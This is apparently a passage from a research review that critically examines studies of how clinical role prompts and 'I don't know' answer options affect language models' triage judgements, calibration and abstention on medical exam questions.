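In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made the same kind of comparison between whole tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They first silenced whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole MLP blocks, which process each token separately. With their main method of finding circuits, silencing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than silencing another task's circuit. When they silenced individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead, the difference was 29.4 points.

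A null result can therefore come from the choice of what to silence, even for tasks as different as addition and science. The neurons in Liang's study are positions in the output of a whole layer, not the neurons inside the MLP blocks. That output feeds into all later components, and each position helps carry many kinds of information. Silencing one could disrupt every role about equally, even if the model used it differently for each role.

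The selection method may also have picked neurons for a reason unrelated to the role. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest and stay nearly constant whatever the text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tests from about 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values did no harm. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports one of about −9,000 at the first token in Qwen2.5-7B. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that such values grow with model size in the Qwen2.5 family.

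Averaging over tokens can make such a neuron look sensitive to a role when only the length of the prompt has changed. Suppose its activation is −9,000 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the average is −60. Adding a role description of 50 tokens changes the average to −45, although the first token's activation is unchanged. That difference of 15 could put the neuron near the top of every role's list, and silencing it would then damage the answers under every role. This would explain the falls of 46 points better than those of 5 or 6 points. Liang and colleagues do not report which neurons they silenced, so this explanation remains a possibility.

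Replacing activations with their averages over many texts, instead of with zero, could reduce this kind of damage. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls using averages slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

Silencing a few layers may also leave much of a role's influence in place. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B eight professional roles, including doctor, and checked whether its replies used words typical of the profession. With the role text, 16 of 24 replies did, compared with only 1 without it. When Xu kept the text but subtracted the role's contribution from one layer at the last token of the prompt, 15 still did. Xu attributes this to the model continuing to attend to the role text as it writes. Liang's intervention was broader, covering every token in four layers, but the other layers could still process the role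 text.

### Why differences that fade could still matter

Liang and colleagues also compared activations directly. For each layer, they rescaled the average activations into proportions that sum to one and measured how far the proportions with a role diverged from those without one. On MedMCQA, the differences were largest in the early and middle layers. In one of the two larger models, they were concentrated in layers 1 to 25 and mostly faded after layer 35. The researchers take this to mean that a role affects how the model encodes the prompt but not the model's core reasoning.

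That inference assumes that the early layers have little effect on the answer. But *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* finds that Llama 3.3 70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how differences in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B affect its answer. They changed one word of the role, for example from "good student" to "bad student", and copied activations from one run into the other. The early MLP layers encoded the role, and attention layers in the middle of the model then used that information to select an answer.

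On average, the negative descriptions lowered the probability of the right answer by only 0.27 percentage points compared with the positive ones. But the model answered some questions correctly under one role and incorrectly under another, and Poonia and Jain used these questions to trace the effect. A small shift doesn't change the answer when the model strongly prefers one option, but it can when two options are almost tied. In medicine, the near ties may be the cases where a doctor's experience matters most, and they would barely affect an average over thousands of exam questions.

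Other studies disagree about whether role differences fade. *Steering at the Source* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Liang's internal tests, and found that the direction in which a role shifts the activations is stable from about layer 20 through the last layer. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, found large differences only in the final third of the layers, though their personas included ethical and political outlooks. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, gave Llama 3.3 70B roles from high-school student to professor, a range of seniority much like Liang's. A simple classifier could identify the model's own level from its activations with more than 60% accuracy at every layer tested, compared with 25% by chance.

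But information that a classifier can find in a layer may not affect the output when it is changed at that layer. In the same experiment, the classifier identified the conversation partner's level best at layer 8, yet changing that information there had almost no effect on the final layer. The same change at layer 36 had 86% of its full effect. The size of a difference at a given layer is therefore a poor measure of its influence on the answer.

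Liang and colleagues' remaining evidence is that activations have almost the same structure under different roles. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same questions in the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-14B, the scores between roles ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. But CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing patterns, so if a role added the same numbers to the activations for every question, the score would still be exactly 1, however large those numbers were.

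Such a shift can change behaviour considerably. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, collected activations from three open models playing up to 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. Adding a fixed shift to the activations, away from the default, made the models more likely to take on a role fully and stop identifying themselves as an AI. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were close to the default. Clinical roles may also be close to it and to each other, which would help explain why Liang's comparisons found so little.

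### Style, reasoning and caution

Liang and colleagues recorded only the chosen options and the activations, so their results can't test the claim that clinical roles mainly change style. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing ratings of answers with and without expert roles. A general expert prompt raised the average rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the rating for readability and directness from 4.90 to 4.72. The accuracy rating stayed at about 4.05. More specialised roles changed style more and slightly lowered accuracy ratings. These ratings and Xu's count of professional words support the view that roles change how answers read.

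A role that changes a model's style may also change its reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as DeepSeek-R1 does, each word becomes part of the input for the next. A role that leads the model to list alternative diagnoses first could therefore change its final diagnosis.

Exam questions also leave little room for a role to change how cautious the model is, so a role that made the model quicker to send patients to hospital could leave the score unchanged. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers evaluating roles have paid little attention to calibration and attitudes to risk in high-stakes settings. Exam scores don't show whether the option a model internally favours matches the answer it writes under each role.

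## How a clinical role shifts judgements of urgency and safety

Triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, is a better test of a model's caution than exam questions, because a model can err by sending too many people to hospital or too few. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, January 2026) is the main study of how a clinical role affects these judgements. It found that telling a model it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases.

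All five models in the study were clinical models, so these figures may not apply to general-purpose models. Recent triage tests suggest that many general-purpose models have less to gain from a clinical role, because they already identify nearly all emergencies.

### Roles, models and cases

The role prompt was a single sentence, "You are a" followed by the role. The researchers compared an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse, a "helpful assistant" and no role. They also tried a bold and a cautious version of the physician. The task instructions and the cases stayed the same, and random sampling was off.

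Four of the five models were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 (2024), with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The fifth, MedGemma-27B (2025), does not. The study covered only clinical models. Running the same test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the general-purpose models underlying HuatuoGPT-o1, would have shown whether medical training changes the effect of a role.

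The emergency cases came from 1,466 patients whom an urban academic hospital saw between 2013 and 2020 for a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. Each record listed symptoms, vital signs and medical history. The 201 routine cases were based on symptoms and came from an earlier study. For each patient, the model had to reply with one letter: A for staying at home, B for routine care or C for emergency care. Some of the contrast between the two sets may have nothing to do with urgency, since the emergency cases cover a single group of illnesses and come from a different source.

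### How the study measured risk

Over-triage means assigning more urgency than a patient needs, and under-triage means assigning less. Over-triage wastes time and hospital beds, while under-triage can delay treatment for a stroke. A patient who needs emergency care cannot be over-triaged, because that is the highest level of urgency.

Abdullahi and colleagues used two measures of risk. "Risk propensity" is the share of all cases that a model labels as emergencies, rightly or wrongly. "Risk sensitivity" is the number of over-triage errors divided by the number of under-triage errors. A high value means that the model overestimates urgency more often than it underestimates it, not that it detects danger well, as the name might suggest.

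Both measures depend on the mix of patients. Emergencies made up 88% of cases, so a model that triaged every case correctly would have a risk propensity of about 0.88. Even for a model with no bias in either direction, most errors would be under-triage, because few patients could be over-triaged.

The study also measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter groups answers by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

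ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*) |,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, its ECE is 30 points.

A final measure, the consistency rate, is the share of readable replies in which the letter the model writes matches the letter to which it internally gives the highest probability.

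### Gains in emergency cases, losses in primary care

On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by about 20 points and cut calibration error by about the same amount, compared with the helpful assistant role or no role. Several of these differences were statistically significant. The largest HuatuoGPT model also became about 4 points more consistent, while other models showed mixed changes or none.

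The same roles often worsened the models' performance in primary care. Accuracy fell by about 10 points, calibration got worse, and consistency fell by about 20 points in some of the smaller models. The researchers call the losses comparable to the gains in their abstract, but their results show a loss of accuracy about half the size of the gain.

They also write that the opposing effects cancel out across all cases, leaving a modest net improvement. That is hard to reconcile with a typical gain of 20 points, because gaining 20 points on the 1,466 emergency cases and losing 10 on the 201 routine ones would leave a net gain of about 16 points. Either they weighted both sets equally when calculating the net figure, or 20 points was the best result and most models gained less. The abstract's wording, "up to" about 20%, supports the second explanation.

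The role of emergency physician is a poor match for a patient with a minor complaint. In the Wharton tests, mismatched roles led Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse many exam questions. Here, the mismatch made triage less accurate.

### Whether the role simply raises urgency

A role could produce this pattern without improving a model's medical judgement. Suppose a model without a role sends 70% of true emergencies to hospital, along with 20% of patients who don't need to go. Adding a role raises both figures by 20 percentage points, to 90% and 40%. Suppose also that there are two clinics with 1,000 patients each.

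| | Clinic with 900 emergencies | Clinic with 100 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the role | 71% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the role | 87% | 63% |
| Missed emergencies | 270 → 90 | 30 → 10 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 20 → 40 | 180 → 360 |

The role raises accuracy by 16 points in the first clinic and lowers it by 16 in the second, although it shifts the model's judgements in the same way in both. With these numbers, the role raises accuracy wherever more than half of the patients are emergencies.

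Lower accuracy does not always mean worse care, however. In the second clinic, the role prevents 20 missed emergencies but adds 180 unnecessary referrals. The change improves care overall only if a missed emergency does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary referral.

Several of the study's measures fit this explanation. Accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two settings. Medical roles raised risk propensity by up to 0.21 (in the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT) and the ratio of over-triage to under-triage by up to 0.76 (in the 70-billion-parameter version).

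But both risk measures would also rise if the role helped a model recognise strokes. A gain of 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergencies means about 293 more correct emergency labels, which alone would raise risk propensity by 0.18. The error ratio would rise too, because there would be fewer under-triage errors to divide by.

The routine cases are better evidence, because a model that had become better at distinguishing urgent patients from others should not do worse on them. But the drop in accuracy on these cases supports the simple explanation only if the new errors were over-triage. A model could also lose accuracy by advising patients who need routine care to stay at home, and a ratio that combines all the cases cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

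The calibration results are also consistent with this, but they add little because the gain in accuracy could explain them on its own. If a model stays 90% confident while its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 30 points to 10. The reverse applies in primary care, where a drop in accuracy would worsen calibration even if the model's confidence did not change.

The idea that a clinical role only raises urgency explains the consistency results less well. If it were correct, the letter a model favours internally and the letter it writes should shift together. In some smaller models, consistency between the two fell by another 20 points in primary care, so the role must have affected one more than the other. One possible reason is that HuatuoGPT writes out its reasoning, which can lead it away from the letter it first favoured. Raised urgency probably accounts for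 part of the role's effect, but the study can't show how much.

If a fixed role helps some patients and harms others, a developer could change the role to suit the case. *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations* tests this in simulated emergencies. The system starts with a "lean" role, which favours fewer tests, and switches to a "safe" role when automated checks find warning signs. This was associated with fewer safety violations, but it depends on the checks detecting dangers that the lean role might miss.

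### "Bold" and "cautious" physicians

Models did not reliably assign more emergency labels when "cautious" was added to the physician role and fewer when "bold" was added, as would be expected if a role works by changing how readily a model calls something an emergency. In three of the five models (the HuatuoGPT versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and MedGemma), both words slightly increased the share of emergency labels over the plain physician role, by up to 0.04.

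The models also differed in whether "cautious" or "bold" led them to label more cases as emergencies. The 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT labelled 72% of cases as emergencies with cautious wording and 69% with bold wording, while MedGemma labelled 85% with cautious wording and 87% with bold. Cautious wording raised the error ratio in three of the HuatuoGPT models, from 0.01 to 0.14 in the largest, but bold wording gave the higher ratio in MedGemma and the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT.

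Even with the cautious prompt, the largest HuatuoGPT was not very safe. It labelled 72% of the whole set as emergencies, which was fewer cases than the 1,466 hospital patients in the set. If all of those patients needed emergency care, the model missed at least 18% of them. A developer would be mistaken to assume that adding "cautious" to the prompt would make the model catch strokes.

One reason may be that a word such as "cautious" does not specify what to be cautious about. A cautious doctor might send more people to hospital, or might hesitate to diagnose a serious illness on thin evidence. Emergency roles may likewise imply both haste and concern for safety. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* varies time pressure and the priority given to safety independently in its prompts, so its design can separate the two.

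Stating the cost of each error is more precise. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, told models how many times more or less serious it was to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is *r* times as costly, the model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above

1 / (1 + *r*).

At *r* = 10, that means referring anyone whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1 in 11, while at *r* = 0.1 the threshold rises to 10 in 11.

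A study reported in July 2026 tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning. The models gave the probability that a patient needed emergency care in one query and made a decision in a separate query. This made it possible to work out which value of *r* best explained the decisions and compare it with the value in the prompt.

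Telling the models how much worse one error was than the other generally moved their decisions in the intended direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek models did so when reasoning was on. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt made one error 10 or 100 times as bad as the other. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their decisions.

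This suggests that developers who want a more cautious model should state the trade-off instead of telling the model to be "cautious". But the two studies used different models and cases, so the comparison does not prove that stating the trade-off would have worked on HuatuoGPT or that "bold" and "cautious" would fail on GPT-5.4. A cleaner test would try both kinds of wording on the same models.

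### What may carry over to general-purpose models

The method of Yamin and colleagues also separates two abilities that accuracy combines: ranking patients by how likely they are to need emergency care, and choosing how high that likelihood must be before recommending it. They measured ranking with the area under the curve (AUROC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

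On 576 cases, the four models in their main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99. When the prompt included no costs, three of them (GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. Prompting these models to treat cases as more urgent could therefore raise the share of emergencies they catch by at most 6 points, far less than the 20-point gain in *The Persona Paradox*. It could also raise the share of other patients wrongly referred by more than 6 points.

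These scores are based on a narrow set of emergencies. The 576 cases come from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only 64 of these cases were clear emergencies. Those 64 were 16 variants each of four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. When Yamin and colleagues added textbook cases and counted borderline ones as emergencies, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, which is still high.

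ChatGPT Health caught only about 48% of the 64 emergencies, so some products have more room to improve. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to the service's threshold for calling a case an emergency. GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly used, ranked the same patients well by urgency. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without increasing unnecessary referrals. They could not test the service directly because OpenAI had withdrawn that version and has not published its system prompt.

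AI models also tended to overestimate urgency in a test of psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 general-purpose models 112 invented cases with four levels of urgency in March 2026. Of 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) were over-triage. The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in all 23 they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence.

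Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The models ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels, a difference that a role could produce. They leaned toward over-triage even without a clinical role, since both system prompts in the study described the model as a general-purpose assistant. When the psychiatric triage instructions and the definitions of the four levels were removed, the models still over-triaged 39.6% of cases and under-triaged 1.4%.

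A small extension of the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues comes closest to testing a clinical role on recent general-purpose models. They told the models to act as an experienced frontline clinician doing remote triage, to distinguish how serious a condition is from how urgent it is, and to choose one of four levels of care. The models received 60 cases rewritten in a patient's words. The table compares this with two conditions that used the same cases without the clinician instruction. In the first, the models replied freely, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then assigned levels of care to all the replies. In the second, the models had to reply with one letter. The Claude figures are for extended reasoning.

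| Model | Free reply | One letter | Clinician instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 74.2% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

The one-letter format is a fairer baseline for the clinician instruction than free replies, because it also makes every model choose a level but doesn't assign a role. Compared with the one-letter format, the instruction improved only the two GPT models, by about 3 points each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15 points lower. The average over the six models was about 4 points lower. Compared with free replies, the instruction seems to help the GPT and Claude models and harm the Gemini models, but that difference combines the effect of the role with the effect of having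 to choose a level.

Each model answered each case only once under the clinician instruction, and each case counts for 1.7 points, so the GPT gains amount to about two cases. The instruction was several paragraphs long and combined the role with advice about urgency, so their effects can't be separated. Both Claude models scored lower with extended reasoning than without it, mainly because they over-triaged patients whose cases included no measurements. This comparison doesn't test the effect of the role, because the same instruction was used with and without extended reasoning, although a clinical role would be expected to push judgements in the same direction.

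The reply format also matters for *The Persona Paradox*, because its models had to answer with a single letter, while most people who ask a chatbot about symptoms get a paragraph. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on the same messages in both formats. On the four clear emergencies, the models under-triaged 21% of the time when they replied with one letter and 50% when they replied freely. All the free replies that counted as misses advised getting seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the level for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many also told the patient to go to hospital if a glucose reading was high or symptoms came back. A choice of three or four letters can't express such conditions exactly, so a role could change the advice in ways that matter to a patient, such as lowering the glucose level at which to go to hospital, without changing the letter.

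A prompt can change how urgent a model judges a case to be without assigning the model a role. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that a prompt modelled on how experienced people recognise familiar situations raised correct advice to stay at home from 13.4% to 29.8%. Correct emergency advice fell from 100% to 98%, although the test contained only two emergency cases. Because 88% of all errors were too urgent, a prompt that lowered urgency could correct more of them than one that raised it.

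### Safety queries and the AI judges

The second half of *The Persona Paradox* used 466 patient questions designed to draw out unsafe replies. The questions covered harmful advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed medical practice, misinformation, and bias. To add pressure, the researchers had the patient in each question say that they had no access to proper care and that a friend had called the remedy fine.

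Three AI judges (GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models) ranked the replies for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. On average, they ranked replies written in medical roles above those written as a helpful assistant or with no role, and they often ranked the cautious physician as safer than the bold one. Telling a model to be "cautious" could therefore improve its safety ranking from an AI judge, even though it failed to control urgency.

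This ranking is less reliable because the two HuatuoGPT judges were ranking replies that included their own, and because the judges seldom agreed on which role came first. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0 and 0.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some results went against the average. For questions that invited unlicensed medical practice, the 70-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT's replies ranked as safer and more helpful with no role than with the physician role. The researchers suggest that a professional role can encourage overconfidence. This is plausible here, since a model told that it is a physician may be more willing to act as one. Some other reversals are too small to support any explanation. For example, the largest model's safety scores on misinformation were 0.56 with no role and 0.55 with the physician role, on a scale where ranking four replies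 at random would give each about 0.52.

### What the clinicians preferred

Three clinicians then compared pairs of replies, one from a medical role and one from a non-medical condition, without knowing which was which. Two were attending physicians with more than ten years of experience, and the third had recently graduated. All three co-wrote the paper. For each pair, they chose the better reply and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

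The clinicians preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the safety judgements they made with at least 50% confidence, and in 83.0% of those made with at least 70% confidence. For the quality of reasoning in the triage cases, they preferred it in 59.2% and 65.5% of judgements, respectively.

These percentages do not estimate how often a medical role gives a safer reply, because the researchers selected the pairs based on the AI judges' preferences. For each task, they chose 25 pairs in which all three judges had preferred the medical role and 25 in which all three had preferred the non-medical one. Such agreement was unusual.

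That selection also allows a check on the researchers' conclusion that the clinicians' choices validate the AI judges on safety. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have preferred the medical role in only 50% of pairs, but the figure was 77.5%. If the confident judgements were split evenly between pairs where the judges preferred the medical reply and pairs where they preferred the other, the clinicians chose the medical reply in at least 55% of the pairs where all three judges had rejected it. The split may have been uneven, because the figure leaves out judgements with low confidence. Still, the result is stronger evidence for the medical roles than for the judges.

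The clinicians agreed moderately on safety, with an average kappa of 0.43, but this figure is based on only 16 responses. For reasoning quality, the researchers report low confidence in 95.9% of responses and could not calculate agreement. The percentage probably counts pairs rather than individual judgements, because 47 out of 49 pairs gives 95.9% and no whole number out of the 149 judgements does. All three clinicians would have rated 49 pairs if one judgement was missing. If the percentage does count pairs, at least one clinician was unsure about nearly every pair.

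The clinicians judged the text without patient outcomes to check it against. Expert roles are known to change the style of an answer, so the clinicians may have preferred medical roles partly because the replies sounded like a doctor's.

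## What happens when "I don't know" is added to the answer choices

Adding an abstention option to an exam question is an easy way to test a model's caution, because a model that picks it has clearly declined to answer. Two studies tried this on medical questions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called MedAbstain and reported that the option makes models more uncertain and their abstention safer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported that models avoid the option, and that some choose more wrong answers when it is available.

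MedAbstain and CLEAR conflict less than they seem to, because MedAbstain mainly measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the answer choices, while CLEAR recorded which choice the model picked. In both studies, models seldom abstained when they should have.

### An earlier test with "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six models answered the original and modified versions of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step.

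All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how many each one lost.

Bedi and colleagues suspect that the models match familiar patterns of question and answer, since the medical reasoning is the same in both forms. But the altered form is also harder, because a model can pick the best of four answers without being sure that the other three are wrong, whereas it must reject all three to choose "None of the other answers".

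"None of the other answers" is a statement about the choices, whereas "I don't know" is a statement about the model's own knowledge. Removing the right answer from a question therefore tests something different from removing information about the patient. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) found that models also struggle to recognise when a question gives too little information to answer.

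### How MedAbstain altered the questions

Machcha and colleagues used 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question had four versions:

- the original
- the original with an abstention option at a random position
- a version without the most important fact, which GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed
- a version with both changes

The right answer stayed among the choices in all four versions, and only that answer counted as correct. Under plain accuracy, abstaining was therefore an error even when the key fact was missing.

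The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, smaller versions of both, open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and MedGemma-4B, a small clinical model. They were told that only one option was correct and were asked for their "best effort" to select it. The prompts printed in the paper do not explain when to abstain, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding "I don't know" as an option, with wording that encouraged an answer.

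### Measuring uncertainty with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. The method needs calibration questions with known answers, and the researchers used 30% of each collection for this.

Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* on question *x*. The simpler of the study's two scoring methods gives each answer the score

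*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*),

so an answer that the model finds unlikely has a high score. The experimenter calculates this score for the right answer to every calibration question and finds the value *q* that 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than *q*:

*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q* }.

If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time.

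For the question about the man with pain on urination, if *q* is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The probabilities below are invented.

| Choice | Four choices | "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydia trachomatis* | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| *Treponema pallidum* | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Systemic lupus erythematosus | 0.04 | 0.03 |
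| "I don't know" | – | 0.16 |
| Answers in the set | 2 | 3 |

With four choices, the set contains chlamydia and *Treponema*. Adding "I don't know" brings in a third member, so measured uncertainty rises by half. But the model still answers chlamydia. (In practice the experimenter would calculate *q* again for the new format, which could change the set further.)

### How much of the rise comes from the extra choice

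On average across the models, adding "I don't know" enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. Machcha and colleagues conclude that abstention options are the main driver of uncertainty. But some of the increase comes from the measure itself, because a question with more choices allows larger sets.

A model with no knowledge of the answers has to include about 90% of the choices in its set to include the right one 90% of the time. That means an average of 4.5 choices when there are five, and 5.4 when "I don't know" is added as a sixth. Its measured uncertainty rises by 0.9 although its knowledge has not changed. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, which got only 29% of the MedQA questions right, showed almost the same increase, with its average set growing from 4.38 to 5.32.

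The table shows average set sizes on MedQA when the models answered directly and saw no worked examples. The questions had five choices, or six with the abstention option. The last two columns show the share of questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Original | Option added | Fact removed | Both | Abstained, option added | Abstained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
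| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.93 | 4.44 | 3.42 | 4.76 | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 | 5.39 | 8.9% | 9.1% |

The first four rows show the most accurate models in this condition, and their results contradict the study's main finding. In all four, removing a fact enlarged the sets more than adding "I don't know" did. GPT-4.1's average set grew by 0.71 when the fact was missing and by 0.11 when the option was added. The main finding reflects the many small models in the comparison, whose sets grew by nearly one choice.

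The second scoring method, which adds up the probabilities of all answers at least as likely as the one in question, gives different results. By this measure, GPT-4.1's average set grew from 4.55 to 5.63 answers when "I don't know" was added, and hardly changed when the fact was missing. But GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly, so a set that contains nearly every choice describes its uncertainty poorly.

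Some results with step-by-step prompts are even less informative. With the simpler method, the sets for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini contained every answer choice, so adding "I don't know" simply increased their size from exactly 5 to exactly 6. In the same table, some figures for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are identical to four decimal places for the original questions and those without the key fact, which suggests a copying error.

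A better control would replace "I don't know" with an obviously wrong answer, such as a broken wrist in the question about urination. If the sets grew just as much, the option to abstain would not explain the increase. Machcha and colleagues did not run this test.

### When the models did abstain

Adding "I don't know" to the answer choices did not reliably lead models to abstain. The four OpenAI models recorded no abstentions in any condition, even when the key fact was missing. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy still fell from 54.0% to 41.0% when the option was added to the original questions. Either the extra option led the model to choose more wrong answers, or the scoring missed some abstentions.

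Machcha and colleagues also report that models abstained more often when given the option. The rate could only rise, because a model without the option had no way to abstain. The increase therefore doesn't show whether the models abstained on the right questions, which is what matters.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether the models abstained on questions they would have got wrong. On the original questions, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 38.2% of the time, and its plain accuracy fell from 54.3% to 38.1%. Its selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions it answered) was 61.6%, so its abstentions removed somewhat more errors than random ones would have. Qwen3-14B abstained 22.2% of the time, but its selective accuracy of 47.9% was almost the same as its baseline accuracy of 47.8%, which is about what random abstention would produce.

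Human annotators also examined a sample of 50 questions that Qwen models had answered. They rated the importance of the missing fact and judged whether a human expert would abstain without it. They considered abstention appropriate for 38 of the 49 altered questions with a label (77.55%). The model abstained on seven of the 49, and the annotators agreed with five of those decisions. Measured against the annotators' judgement, rather than whether the model would have been wrong, abstention had a precision of 71.43% and a recall of 13.16%.

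The low recall is the clearer result, since the model answered 33 of the 38 questions on which it should have abstained. The researchers take the precision to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 78%, because abstention was appropriate for that share of the questions. The sample provides no evidence that the model could tell which questions had become unanswerable, though seven abstentions are too few to rule it out.

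### Three wordings of the same option

In CLEAR, Guo and colleagues kept the facts in each question but replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They tested 15 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenge. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 400 questions from each set.

The wording of the option to abstain made a large difference. On JAMA cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when the fourth option was "None of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong answer. Choosing at random would have meant abstaining 25% of the time. Most of the other models preferred the three wordings in the same order. Even when there was only one wrong answer, models chose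 "I need assistance" just 36% of the time on average.

Guo and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent because each one avoids a wrong answer. They suggest that models abstain less often as the wording gives them less authority. Part of the gap between "None of the above" and "I don't know" may have a simpler explanation. If a model has ruled out every listed answer, "None of the above" is correct, but "I don't know" may be inaccurate, because the model may be able to name the diagnosis that is missing from the list.

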